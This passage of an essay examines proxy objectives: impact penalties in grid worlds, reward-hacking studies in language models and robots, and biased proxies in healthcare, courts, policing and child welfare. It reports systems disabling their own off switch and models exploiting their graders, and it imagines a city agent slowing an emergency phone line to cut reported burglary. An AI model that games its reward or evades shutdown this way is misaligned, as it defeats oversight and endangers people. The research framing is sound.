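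Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where a system had to reach a goal without, for example, wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. But the basic version still disabled its own off switch. Its penalty covered effects only one step ahead, and the shutdown would have come later, so the penalty for disabling the switch was 1 point instead of 250. Comparing longer simulated futures addresses this but requires a good model of the world.

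The method does not guarantee in general that a system will be safe. A high *λ* can also stop the system from working at all. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and removed all of the system's other abilities, so a system with *λ* above 1 never finished its task.

The random goals are the best evidence that designers can define low impact without describing human values. Designers still have to choose how to describe the world, what counts as doing nothing, and how large *λ* should be. If the description includes streets and patrol cars but not residents' fear, frightening people has no direct effect on the penalty. Grid worlds largely hide this problem because they contain only a few squares and objects.

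### Low impact in a system meant to change a city

System C is meant to have a large effect. Lower crime would change when shops open, what homes cost and how busy the courts are, and the penalty would apply to all these changes.

Suppose System C's reward is the fraction by which reported burglary falls. It can improve street lighting, which cuts reports by 20 per cent, or slow the phone line for reporting burglaries, which cuts them by 90 per cent. Its five auxiliary goals are keeping shops open late, filling street markets, selling burglar alarms, running school sports and collecting reports by phone. If it does nothing, it will still be able to score 20 on each auxiliary goal.

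| | Street lighting | Slow phone line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Changes in the five scores | +4, +3, −3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, −15 |
| Penalty before multiplying by *λ* | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Better than doing nothing if *λ* is below | 2 | 6 |

No value of *λ* makes System C choose the lighting. The slow phone line scores higher than the lighting unless *λ* is above 14, and then doing nothing scores higher than either. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could lower *λ* gradually until a system does something useful, but in this example System C would slow the phone line first.

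Giving the phone goal ten times the weight would solve the problem, since System C would then choose the lighting for any *λ* between 1.4 and 5.6. But choosing that weight means judging that people's access to the police matters more than alarm sales. Even the drop of 15 depends on the damage being hard to undo. If System C could restore the phone line at any time, its ability to collect reports would barely change, though callers might die while the line was down.

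A penalty based on comparison with doing nothing can lead a system to undo its own work. If the penalty measures how today's city differs from the city that would exist had System C never acted, it will apply again every year that crime stays low. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that rescues a vase, collects its reward, and then throws the vase away to reduce the penalty. System C could likewise collect a reward for cutting burglary and then let burglary return.

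Their remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. This removes the incentive to undo good work, but then no single comparison measures how much the city has changed over ten years of small steps. And once System C runs the phone line, doing nothing could mean leaving calls unanswered.

A city could exempt the intended effect and penalise all others, but it would have to decide which changes count as intended. If safer streets raise rents and push out poorer tenants, some residents will see this as a side effect and others as part of the success. Armstrong's view that judging which side effects are acceptable requires human values therefore holds for System C, even though random goals were enough in a grid world.

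*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments. But Overman and Bayati (2026) have since adapted the idea to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from separate overseers.

### Results from large models

Penalties for leaving the baseline have been tested much more in large models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model could exploit the program that graded its work. With no restraint, the model did so 49.8 per cent of the time when its instructions cast it as a programmer. A strong KL penalty suppressed the cheating but also prevented most of the improvement that training was meant to produce, leaving the model's accuracy within 3 percentage points of its level before training.

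Researchers have therefore looked for more selective restraints. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that a KL penalty on each token, or piece of a word, limits improvement too much. It instead constrains the overall distribution of answers in the reward model's internal representations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes training a model under task-specific instructions while penalising changes in how it responds under its default instructions.

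Another approach is to keep the system where its reward is reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely change its reward, because the reward model tends to be more accurate there. The method outperformed a KL penalty in a range of experiments and prevented a model from fooling the judge that marked its mathematics. Part of the evidence is that a GPT model preferred the resulting answers more often, which is itself a proxy measure.

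*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) presents a method that lowers the scores of answers for which the reward model's uncertainty is high. A system can then choose an unusual answer if the uncertainty is low, whereas a KL penalty would discourage that choice. But the method cannot correct the reward model's errors on answers for which its uncertainty is low.

Softer selection has also had limited success in robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that generate 75 candidate actions and score them for safety and progress. Without any selection, the robots' safe completion rate was 43.8 per cent. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates, much as a quantilizer does, raised that rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but spreading it too widely lost most of the gain. No single setting gave both the highest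 safe completion rate and the fewest safety violations for every type of scoring error, so a developer would need to know how the scores were wrong before choosing one.

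## How proxy targets have fared in deployed decision systems

Hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare agencies have mostly used AI to predict an outcome, leaving people to decide what to do about it. Their systems resemble System A, the imagined forecasting tool, much more than System C, so they rarely fail by searching too hard for a high score. More often, they fail because the target variable differs from the outcome decision-makers care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram to separate five sources of this difference.

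A judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial (*D*). She wants to know whether he would commit a crime if released (*Y*\*), but the records show only whether police arrested him again (*Y*). The model's input is the defendant's file (*X*), while the judge also learns things in court that are not in the file (*Z*).

| Source of bias | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | *Y* differs systematically from *Y*\* | Police catch some offenders and miss others |
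| Intervention effects | *D* changes the outcome | Drug treatment ordered by the judge prevents the crime |
| Selective labels | The outcome is on record only after some decisions | Nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done |
| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on who people were | Courts detained one group more often, so the data contain fewer of its members |
| Confounding | *Z* affected both the decision and the outcome | A supportive family persuaded the judge to release the defendant and also kept him out of trouble |

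Measurement error can affect any prediction, but the other problems arise only when the decision affects the outcome. A model that estimates the nutrients in a meal avoids these other problems because no decision changes the meal.

These biases can combine. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files, but half have supportive families, whom only the judge sees. If released, 10 per cent of those with supportive families and 50 per cent of the others would offend. The judge releases 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, and 14 of these 100 people offend. A model trained on these outcomes will estimate the risk at 14 per cent. If the court relied on that figure and released everyone with such a file, 60 of the 200, or 30 per cent, would offend.

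An ordinary accuracy test would miss this error, because the test data come from the same judge's releases. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish prediction from measurement, which is deciding how the records stand for the real outcome. Held-out data can test only the prediction. Five of the published methods they review assume that *Y* and *Y*\* are the same. They recommend the Oracle Test, among other remedies. In this thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, designers imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and ask what would still worry them.

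### Medical costs in place of medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes aim to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest need, and commonly use software that predicts each patient's medical costs as a proxy for need. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

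*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using 2013 to 2015 records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The tool predicts a patient's costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

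Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe illness among Black patients. But the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients scoring in the top 5 per cent, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

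The scores could be fair on cost and unfair on health because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because poorer patients may struggle to reach a doctor even when they have insurance, and because discrimination and distrust reduce the care that Black patients receive. Using cost as a proxy for health therefore introduces measurement error. The Oracle Test detects this error because even a perfect forecast of costs would rank many Black patients below white patients who were no sicker.

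A simulation estimated the size of the gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with less healthy Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Real software could not be expected to match this, because it had to predict each patient's health for the coming year, whereas the simulation used their actual health in that year.

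They also trained three new models, identical except for the target variable. The table shows what share of each outcome came from patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
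| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs almost doubled the Black share of the selected group. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending but nearly as much of its avoidable spending, which such programmes can most plausibly reduce. A hospital could therefore have chosen a better proxy for need with little harm to its financial aims.

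The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to try a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

That is a large improvement in scores, but the test did not measure whether anyone received better care. Some of the improvement also follows from the test's design, because the new target includes health and the test uses health to evaluate the scores. A count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, so it probably understates the need of some of the same patients whom the cost measure overlooked.

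Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 per cent. System A could have the same problem, because it relies on a commander to notice when its list is wrong.

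### Arrest in place of offending

Courts use risk scores to help release defendants who will return for trial and commit no new crimes. The usual proxy for offending is a new arrest. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, note that researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts re-arrest also predicts reoffending. Many studies have found racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates.

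Suppose courts release 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 300 in each group reoffend. Police arrest 100 of the reoffenders in the first group and 150 in the second, which is more heavily policed. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the second group as 50 per cent riskier, although both groups reoffended at the same rate.

Courts cannot fix this as easily as the hospital could, because no laboratory test reveals who has committed a crime. Courts know who missed a hearing, so they could predict failure to appear separately, but that is a different concern from crime. They could also use a *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how wrong a proxy would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues developed one for measurement error in risk scores. In the example, the groups' rates of offending could be equal if police were 1.5 times as likely to catch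 an offender from the second group. The court can then look for evidence on whether policing differs by that much. The analysis does not correct anyone's score, but it shows how much the score depends on an assumption about the police.

### Lists of people at risk

Police have also scored people who are not facing any charge. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) recounts how a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel in late 2013 to warn him not to commit further crimes. McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, was one of about 400 people on a "heat list", later known as the Strategic Subject List. The list was meant to prevent gun violence by identifying the people most likely to commit or suffer it. The scores drew on social ties and criminal records, and an arrest raised a person's score even if no conviction followed.

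The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the record of a workshop, reports that three of Chicago's 405 murder victims in the first year had been on the list. The 400 people on the list made up about one in 6,750 of the city's 2.7 million residents but one in 135 of the victims, about 50 times their share of the population, so the low count alone does not show that the list could not predict murder.

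The list therefore identified people in unusual danger but was of little use for prevention. It missed 402 victims, and roughly 99 per cent of those it named survived the year. Officers had no clear guidance on what to do with the names, and an evaluation found no sign that the pilot reduced gun violence. Developers produced a second version with more regular updates, but the police never made it part of their operations. The department stopped using the list after a critical review by the city's inspector general.

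In Operation LASER, Los Angeles police scored people and sought out those with high scores, which could raise their scores further. People received five points for some offences or for gang membership, and one point for each contact with the police. Someone who started with five points for gang membership could reach ten after five stops without committing any crime. An audit found that some people on the programme's list had no points, and that many had no arrests for violent or gun-related crimes. The city ended the programme in 2019.

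Purves, Davis and Gilbert describe a similar system in Pasco County, Florida, in *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. It could raise people's scores for appearing in five or more crime reports, even as victims or witnesses, so repeatedly reporting burglaries could make someone appear more likely to commit them.

The best results for work with high-risk people come from *focused deterrence*, in which police and community groups offer them help and warn them of closer police attention. Thomas Abt, a researcher on violence at the University of Maryland, told the workshop that 19 of 24 evaluations had found noteworthy reductions in crime. The evaluations did not use random assignment, and because they tested the whole programme, they do not show how much the choice of people contributed. They suggest, however, that a rough way of choosing people can be useful if the police have something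 helpful to offer them.

### The feedback loop in crime forecasts

Police use place-based systems to prevent crime, but the systems forecast only the incidents that residents report or officers discover. Ensign and colleagues use an urn of coloured balls to show what happens when a system like System B learns only from its own patrols:

1. The urn starts with one red ball for every recorded crime in district A and one black ball for every recorded crime in district B.
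2. Each morning, the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district and returns the ball to the urn.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on any day in either district. Because police used to patrol A more often, the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer will spend about 600 days in A and find 60 crimes, and about 400 days in B and find 40. The urn then contains 120 red balls and 80 black, so after 1,000 days of evidence the system still sends 60 per cent of patrols to A. This share will vary by chance in any single run, but it has no tendency to move towards the correct 50 per cent.

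If the crime rates differ even slightly, the system eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove this for rates of 10 per cent in district A and 11 per cent in district B. B supplies 52.4 per cent of the new balls when it receives half the patrols, and 62.3 per cent when it receives 60 per cent of them. B's share of new balls always exceeds its current share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising.

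That proof concerns the very long run. If there are 50 balls of each colour at the start, B's share would take about 7,000 discovered crimes to reach 60 per cent, or more than 180 years of daily patrols. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or the system discards old data. In a simulation based on Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. One district had an estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day and the other 2.82, so the first should have received 57 per cent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the system moved towards sending every patrol there.

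Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts, wherever the officer is. The next table uses Ensign and colleagues' formula to calculate B's long-run share of patrols, assuming that residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates:

| Crime rates in A and B | Correct share for B | Discovered crimes only | Discovered and reported crimes, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
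| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% |

The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that police mainly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and matters much less for burglary, which victims often report.

Ensign and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the forecasting software unchanged. The police department discards some records of crimes that officers discover, with a higher discard rate in districts they visit more often. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but A receives 90 per cent of patrols. Officers might discover nine crimes in A for every one in B. If the department discards 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's, it keeps an average of 0.9 from each, and the districts look equal. In simulations of the commercial forecasting program PredPol, the original forecasts varied wildly and did not settle at the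 correct ratio. With the repair, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

The repair assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers in A stop twice as many people per shift and so find twice as many offences, the repaired system will still estimate twice as much crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might fail without this assumption. Their model also leaves out prevention. A visible patrol that deters burglars will lower the count in its own district, and the system may then move the patrol elsewhere because the count has fallen.

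### What happened in Oakland's data

Lum and Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records. For comparison, they estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

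They then calculated which places the algorithm would have selected on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar. In another simulation, they added 20 per cent to the crimes in each selected place to represent what extra officers might find. The algorithm's forecasts then became increasingly concentrated in those places.

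The Markup (2021), an investigative technology news organisation, points out that this study did not examine predictions that PredPol had supplied. Los Angeles used the software to forecast car theft and theft from cars, and PredPol's forecasts do not use arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included crime reports that led to no arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because a health survey offered an independent check. She argued that uneven reporting would bias forecasts of other crimes too.

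Her general argument is sound, but the size of the bias depends on the crime. Victims in Portland said they had reported between 50 and 70 per cent of burglaries. Even if residents of one district reported burglary twice as often as residents of another, the distortion would be far smaller than a 200-fold gap in arrests. The Oakland case is strong evidence against forecasting drug crime from police records, but much weaker evidence against forecasting car theft from victims' reports.

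Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied arrests in Los Angeles, where police had used PredPol, and found no statistically significant change in racial disparities. According to Purves and colleagues, this was the only published study of PredPol's effect on racial disparities in arrests. Brantingham and Mohler developed PredPol, so they were not independent. The result is also compatible with PredPol preserving whatever disparities already existed.

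### Trials that measured crime

An accurate or unbiased forecast may still prevent nothing. Youngsub Lee of University College London and his colleagues reviewed 161 studies of place-based prediction, and 155 of them looked back at old data and mostly measured accuracy. The other six tested a police response in the field. One concerned traffic accidents, and the rest had mixed but partly favourable results:

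| Target of the trial | Police response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Various crimes (2008) | Changes to places, arrests and patrols | 19.8% reduction, significant against the control group |
| Violence (2011) | Targeted patrols and CCTV | Hospital admissions fell from 7 to 5 per 100,000 people, against a rise from 5 to 8 elsewhere |
| Property crime (2014) | Directed patrols | No significant effect |
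| Property and violent crime, Philadelphia (2021) | Alerts to officers, marked cars or unmarked cars | 31% reduction in property crime with marked cars only |
| Social harm, including drug overdoses (2021) | Vehicle or foot patrols | Harm fell by $38.60 for every 10.4 minutes of policing |

The 2011 trial is the most informative about proxies because it used hospital admissions, which police cannot reclassify. Police-recorded woundings rose from 54 to 82 in the area with the programme. That would look like failure without the comparison area, where they rose from 54 to 114.

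In a Philadelphia trial, property crime fell only where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, so telling officers about the forecasts was not enough. The National Academies' summary reports a 31 per cent fall but gives no margin of error, and violent crime did not change. The trial still supports the view that a forecast's usefulness depends on how police respond to it.

Comparing forecast-led patrols with ordinary policing also does not show how much the forecasts contributed, because extra patrols might have worked just as well in places that an experienced sergeant chose. Mohler and colleagues ran a fairer test with the Los Angeles police in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), comparing patrols directed by software with patrols directed by human crime analysts.

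PredPol's effect in everyday use in Los Angeles is harder to judge. After almost ten years of use, the city's inspector general found that officers had not consistently recorded how long they spent in the forecast areas. The police department dropped the software in 2020, and some other cities have since banned predictive policing.

At the 2024 workshop, the criminologist David Weisburd said the original forecasting applications had "come and gone", while police went on using newer algorithms. Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, expected companies to build prediction into officers' everyday software, so a department might acquire it without deciding to. The knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England, cited in a 2026 study, is one example of hotspot mapping that has outlasted the early American systems.

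The choice of data also affects which responses seem natural. PredPol uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, so it gives police little reason to do anything except send a patrol. Risk Terrain Modeling, which Purves and colleagues also describe, adds features of each place. If it links car theft to poor street lighting, the city can repair the lights. The added features make the forecast more useful for prevention, even if the target variable is still recorded crime.

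### Foster placement in place of harm to children

Child welfare agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can easily investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives call workers a risk score to help them choose which reports to investigate. The goal is to protect children from harm, but much of that harm is never recorded, so the tool predicts whether the authorities will place a child in foster care.

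Vaithianathan and colleagues defended placement as a reasonable proxy for harm by comparing the scores with hospital records. Coston and colleagues report that the scores also identified children who were more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later. Guerdan and colleagues call this check *outcome cross-validation* because it tests a model trained on one proxy against other proxies.

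Injuries are a good choice for such a test because hospitals treat injured children whether or not an agency has investigated their families, while placement is recorded only for cases that call workers sent for investigation. But a hungry or neglected child may never reach a hospital, so injuries cover only part of the harm. The test also cannot show whether using the tool makes children safer, which would require comparing similar cases with and without it.

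Placement has the same weakness as arrest because both partly reflect officials' decisions. Suppose 10 per cent of children in each of two communities face serious harm. If the agency removes half of the harmed children in one community and 80 per cent in the other, a model that predicts placement perfectly will rate the second community's average risk 60 per cent higher. The scores could still identify injured children well within each community, so the hospital check might not reveal the problem.

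Effective support can also make a family look as if it didn't need support. Suppose that in a group of 100 families with similar files, 40 would have a child placed in foster care without support, but only 10 with it. If the agency supported 80 of these families, the records will show about 16 placements. A second group of 100 families has 20 placements with or without support. A model trained on the records will rank the second group as riskier, and an agency that relied on this ranking would move its support to families for whom it makes no difference.

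The remedy is to predict what would happen without support. The 20 unsupported families in the first set had about 8 placements, which gives the correct risk of 40 per cent. This works only if the file contains everything that influenced both the agency's choice and the outcome. If call workers gave support to the families who sounded most desperate on the phone, the unsupported families were safer to begin with, and the estimate will be too low.

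Guerdan and colleagues also describe a method by De-Arteaga and colleagues that changes the target variable. The model is trained to predict the experts' decision where they consistently make the same one, and the recorded outcome elsewhere. If experienced call workers always investigate reports of babies with burns, for example, the model will learn to flag such reports even when no placement followed. This adds knowledge that placement records lack, but it depends on the experts being right when they agree, and the model will also learn any prejudice they share against certain families.

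## What makes a partial measure good enough

Every decision system described so far had a flawed target variable, and any replacement would have one too. A city deciding whether to keep System A, the imagined forecasting tool, therefore needs to know both the tool's flaws and what would happen without it.

### What to compare a system with

Rohin Shah asked Clarke whether people would really choose higher crime with only human bias over lower crime with a biased algorithm. If officers already patrol one neighbourhood too heavily on instinct, removing the algorithm will leave their bias in place.

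Clarke replied that using the algorithm may entrench it or set a precedent, and this year's figures would leave out that risk.

Suppose forecasting software would prevent 60 burglaries a year, and in two years the city could replace it with a lighting programme that would prevent 150 a year. If buying the software doesn't delay the lighting programme, the city will prevent 570 burglaries over five years, compared with 450 if it waits for the lighting. But if the software becomes so entrenched that the lighting arrives three years late, the total falls to 300. Nobody can measure such a delay in advance, though an end date in the software contract would probably shorten it.

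Shah's choice also arises only if the algorithm lowers crime, and he said he had very little information about the scale of the problem. Field trials of crime forecasting have had mixed results, so a city cannot assume the benefit.

Nor is human instinct the only alternative. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the term *bureaucratic counterfactual* for what an organisation would do without a predictive model. This is often a manual rule that gives priority to certain categories of people or places. The choice between alternatives can change the verdict, as in this invented example:

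| How the city assigns patrols | Burglaries a year | Needless stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' instinct | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Forecasting software | 940 | 5,200 |
| Last year's ten worst streets | 945 | 4,600 |

Using the software instead of instinct prevents 60 more burglaries but leads to 200 more stops. Using it instead of the simple rule prevents 5 more burglaries but leads to 600 more stops.

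Real comparisons are harder because software is often introduced together with other reforms. In New Jersey, a bail reform that took effect in 2017 gave judges an algorithmic risk assessment to inform pretrial release decisions. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67 per cent, but warn that the effect of such tools is difficult to separate from that of wider changes in how prosecutors work.

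A comparison should also cover how easily people can discover mistakes. In the discussion with Clarke, Shah argued that machine learning systems are easier to interpret than humans. Another commenter replied that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because you can ask the editor. Both points apply to policing. A commander can explain why she sent officers to a street, although her explanation may be wrong. Nobody can question a forecasting program like this, but an auditor can rerun it with one input changed and see how the forecast differs.

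### Unfinished instructions

People already rely on instructions that leave most things out. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what each side must do in every situation. Most contracts are incomplete, partly because nobody can foresee every situation. For example, a security firm's contract to reduce theft from a car park probably won't forbid the guards from frightening customers away. The guards know not to do this, the firm wants to keep the contract, and a court could treat the missing rule as an implied term.

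This is a reply to the argument that a safe objective has to include everything people care about. The car-park contract includes almost none of it, but works because culture and law fill the gaps. On this view, researchers should try to build AI that fills gaps in an objective as people do, by drawing on the norms and laws around it.

Software can use only some of this support. PredPol's formula uses the type, time and place of past crimes, so a norm against harassing residents cannot affect its forecasts. A language model can describe such norms, and System C, the imagined agent with wide powers over a city, could probably explain why it should not slow down the emergency phone line. But guards who know a norm also have reasons to follow it, such as shame or fear of losing their jobs, while an AI system has a reason to follow it only if its training provides one.

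Courts cannot punish a program either. They may be able to hold the police department or the software company liable, which gives those organisations a reason to prevent harm, but only if someone notices the harm and can bring a case. Lawsuits are also slow. System B, which sends out patrols without a commander, would make 730 daily plans during a two-year case.

System A gives the commander a ranked list of streets. The list is an incomplete instruction, and she supplies the norms it omits, as the guards do. With System B, the city has to write down the important norms in advance, such as a limit on patrols in any one district. This is manageable because System B can only send patrols, but for System C the city would need rules about almost everything.

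Local norms can also cause harm. If officers in a department think it normal to discourage rape complaints, leaving them to fill the gaps will preserve that practice.

### Making a measure harder to exploit

A city needs less outside support if its measures are hard to manipulate. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes several ways to design such measures, each with drawbacks.

One way to improve a partial measure is to combine it with others. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's rating, art counts for nothing. Adding even a crude measure of art, such as time spent in art classes, reduces the pressure to cancel those classes. Similarly, a police department that counts complaints as well as burglaries gives its commanders a reason to avoid needless searches.

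Adding measures helps little if the same trick works on all of them. Manheim gives the example of testing students in more subjects when they cheat on tests. Recorded burglary, robbery and car theft would all fall if the police phone line were slow. A city would therefore learn more by adding one count from hospitals than three more from police records.

Combining results into a single figure can also reverse a comparison, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. In this example, North solves a larger share of both kinds of crime but looks much worse overall:

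| Department | Violent crimes solved | Burglaries solved | All crimes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | 195 of 1,000 (19.5%) |
| South | 275 of 500 (55%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 325 of 1,000 (32.5%) |

Most of North's cases are burglaries, which are harder to solve. Keeping the categories separate shows this but makes an overall ranking more difficult.

A city can also vary what it measures. Suppose a good result earns a commander 10 points, and manipulating any one measure takes effort worth 3 points. If she knows which measure will count, manipulating it gains her 7 points. If the city picks one of five measures at random after the year ends, manipulating one earns her 2 points on average, for a net loss of 1. Honest work that improves all five measures still earns 10 points, but slowing the phone line would also earn 10 if it improved all five.

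On average, this lottery creates the same incentives as giving each measure a weight of one fifth. It saves money because the city has to collect only one measure a year, but it gives no extra protection against a program that maximizes its expected reward.

Choosing the measure afterwards can limit manipulation more, because an evaluator can discard any figure that someone seems to have manipulated. But the evaluator may abuse this discretion, and people may consider it unfair. Manheim therefore suggests leaving only part of the measure open, such as the weights, and having someone not directly involved make the choice. Secrecy also makes manipulation harder, but people gradually infer a secret measure from who receives rewards. Secrecy is particularly hard to justify in a public body, where people expect to know how officials judge performance.

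Another option is to reward people for reaching a standard instead of maximizing a score. This reduces the pressure to cheat, but a limit can become a target. After regulators capped flight crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

A measure's purpose can also change after it is introduced. A phonics check for young pupils in the UK was supposed to identify those who might struggle to read, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. The same could happen to System A's forecasts if a police chief began to judge commanders by whether crime fell below the forecast. Manheim recommends imagining how people might exploit a measure before introducing it, and setting dates to review it.

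### Mapping goals onto data

Before choosing measures, designers can check which parts of a goal the available data can represent. Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, did this for a British law-enforcement agency that wanted help identifying suspects in online sexual offences against children. They used KAOS, a software-engineering method that breaks a goal into smaller goals until one person or program can be responsible for each. Goals that the software must meet become requirements, and those that depend on people or conditions outside it become assumptions.

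The researchers interviewed eleven investigators and derived 557 goals. Of these, 499 concerned what the system should do, and 203 of those were assumptions. After discussing the other 296, the researchers chose 30 requirements for a prototype. They assigned 15 to machine learning, 13 to ordinary software and two to the investigators.

Work often stalled on goals such as preventing "high harm", because investigators interpreted the term differently and the team could not connect it to the case files. Goals that were too narrow had too few examples to train a reliable model, and goals that were too broad had examples too varied to learn from easily.

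Each model also needed a minimum standard. Alrajeh and colleagues give the example of a precision of at least 0.75 (three quarters of the passages a model flags are relevant) and a recall of at least 0.85 (the model finds 85 per cent of the relevant passages). They cared more about recall, because missing a relevant passage seemed riskier than a false alarm. They report results for two types of model on each of three tasks. In two tasks, one type meets both example standards, but in the third neither does. When a model performed badly, the team could improve the labels, revise the goal or give the task to a person.

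This was a prototype, so it offers no evidence that the method helps investigators protect more children. The method can also favour goals that happen to have good data. Its main advantage is that it makes the missing pieces visible, as a similar map for System A would:

| Part of preventing burglary | Responsibility | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast burglary reports on each street | Software | Compare with later reports |
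| Residents report burglary equally often in every district | Assumption | Victim survey |
| Send officers to the right streets | Commander | Patrol records |
| Visible officers deter burglars on those streets | Assumption | Controlled trial |
| Avoid needless stops | Commander and officers | Stop records and complaints |

An ordinary accuracy test checks only the top row.

### Testing whether decisions work

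Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a predictive model is a policy change, and that evaluators should measure how it affects decisions and their results. A very accurate forecast can still be useless. Suppose a city has 400 burglaries a year across 100 streets and enough officers to patrol only ten streets. System A perfectly predicts the number of burglaries on each street.

| Streets | Burglaries without patrols | Share that patrols would deter | Burglaries that patrols would prevent |
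|---|---|---|---|
| 10 streets that back onto alleys | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 shopping streets | 80 | 50% | 40 |

The other 80 streets have 120 burglaries in total. System A puts the alley streets at the top of its list, and the commander sends her officers there. Half of the city's burglaries happen on those ten streets, but the burglars come in through the alleys, where officers on the street can't see them, so the patrols prevent nothing. If a less accurate forecast had put the shopping streets first, the patrols would have prevented 40 burglaries.

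Successful patrols would also make the forecast look worse. The forecast would have predicted 80 burglaries on the shopping streets, but only 40 would have occurred.

To prevent as many burglaries as possible, the department needs to know the effect of a patrol on each street *s*:

$$\tau(s) = E[Y_0(s) - Y_1(s)]$$

Here *Y*₀ is the number of burglaries without a patrol and *Y*₁ is the number with one. System A estimates only *Y*₀. This would be enough to rank the streets if patrols deterred the same share of burglaries everywhere, but someone has to test whether they do.

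Some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the chance of rain, and argued that many policy problems are similar. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reply that they have not found a real problem where the best response can be chosen without a causal model. In their example, a student may be very likely to leave school because of a planned move to another city, and extra teaching would do little to prevent that.

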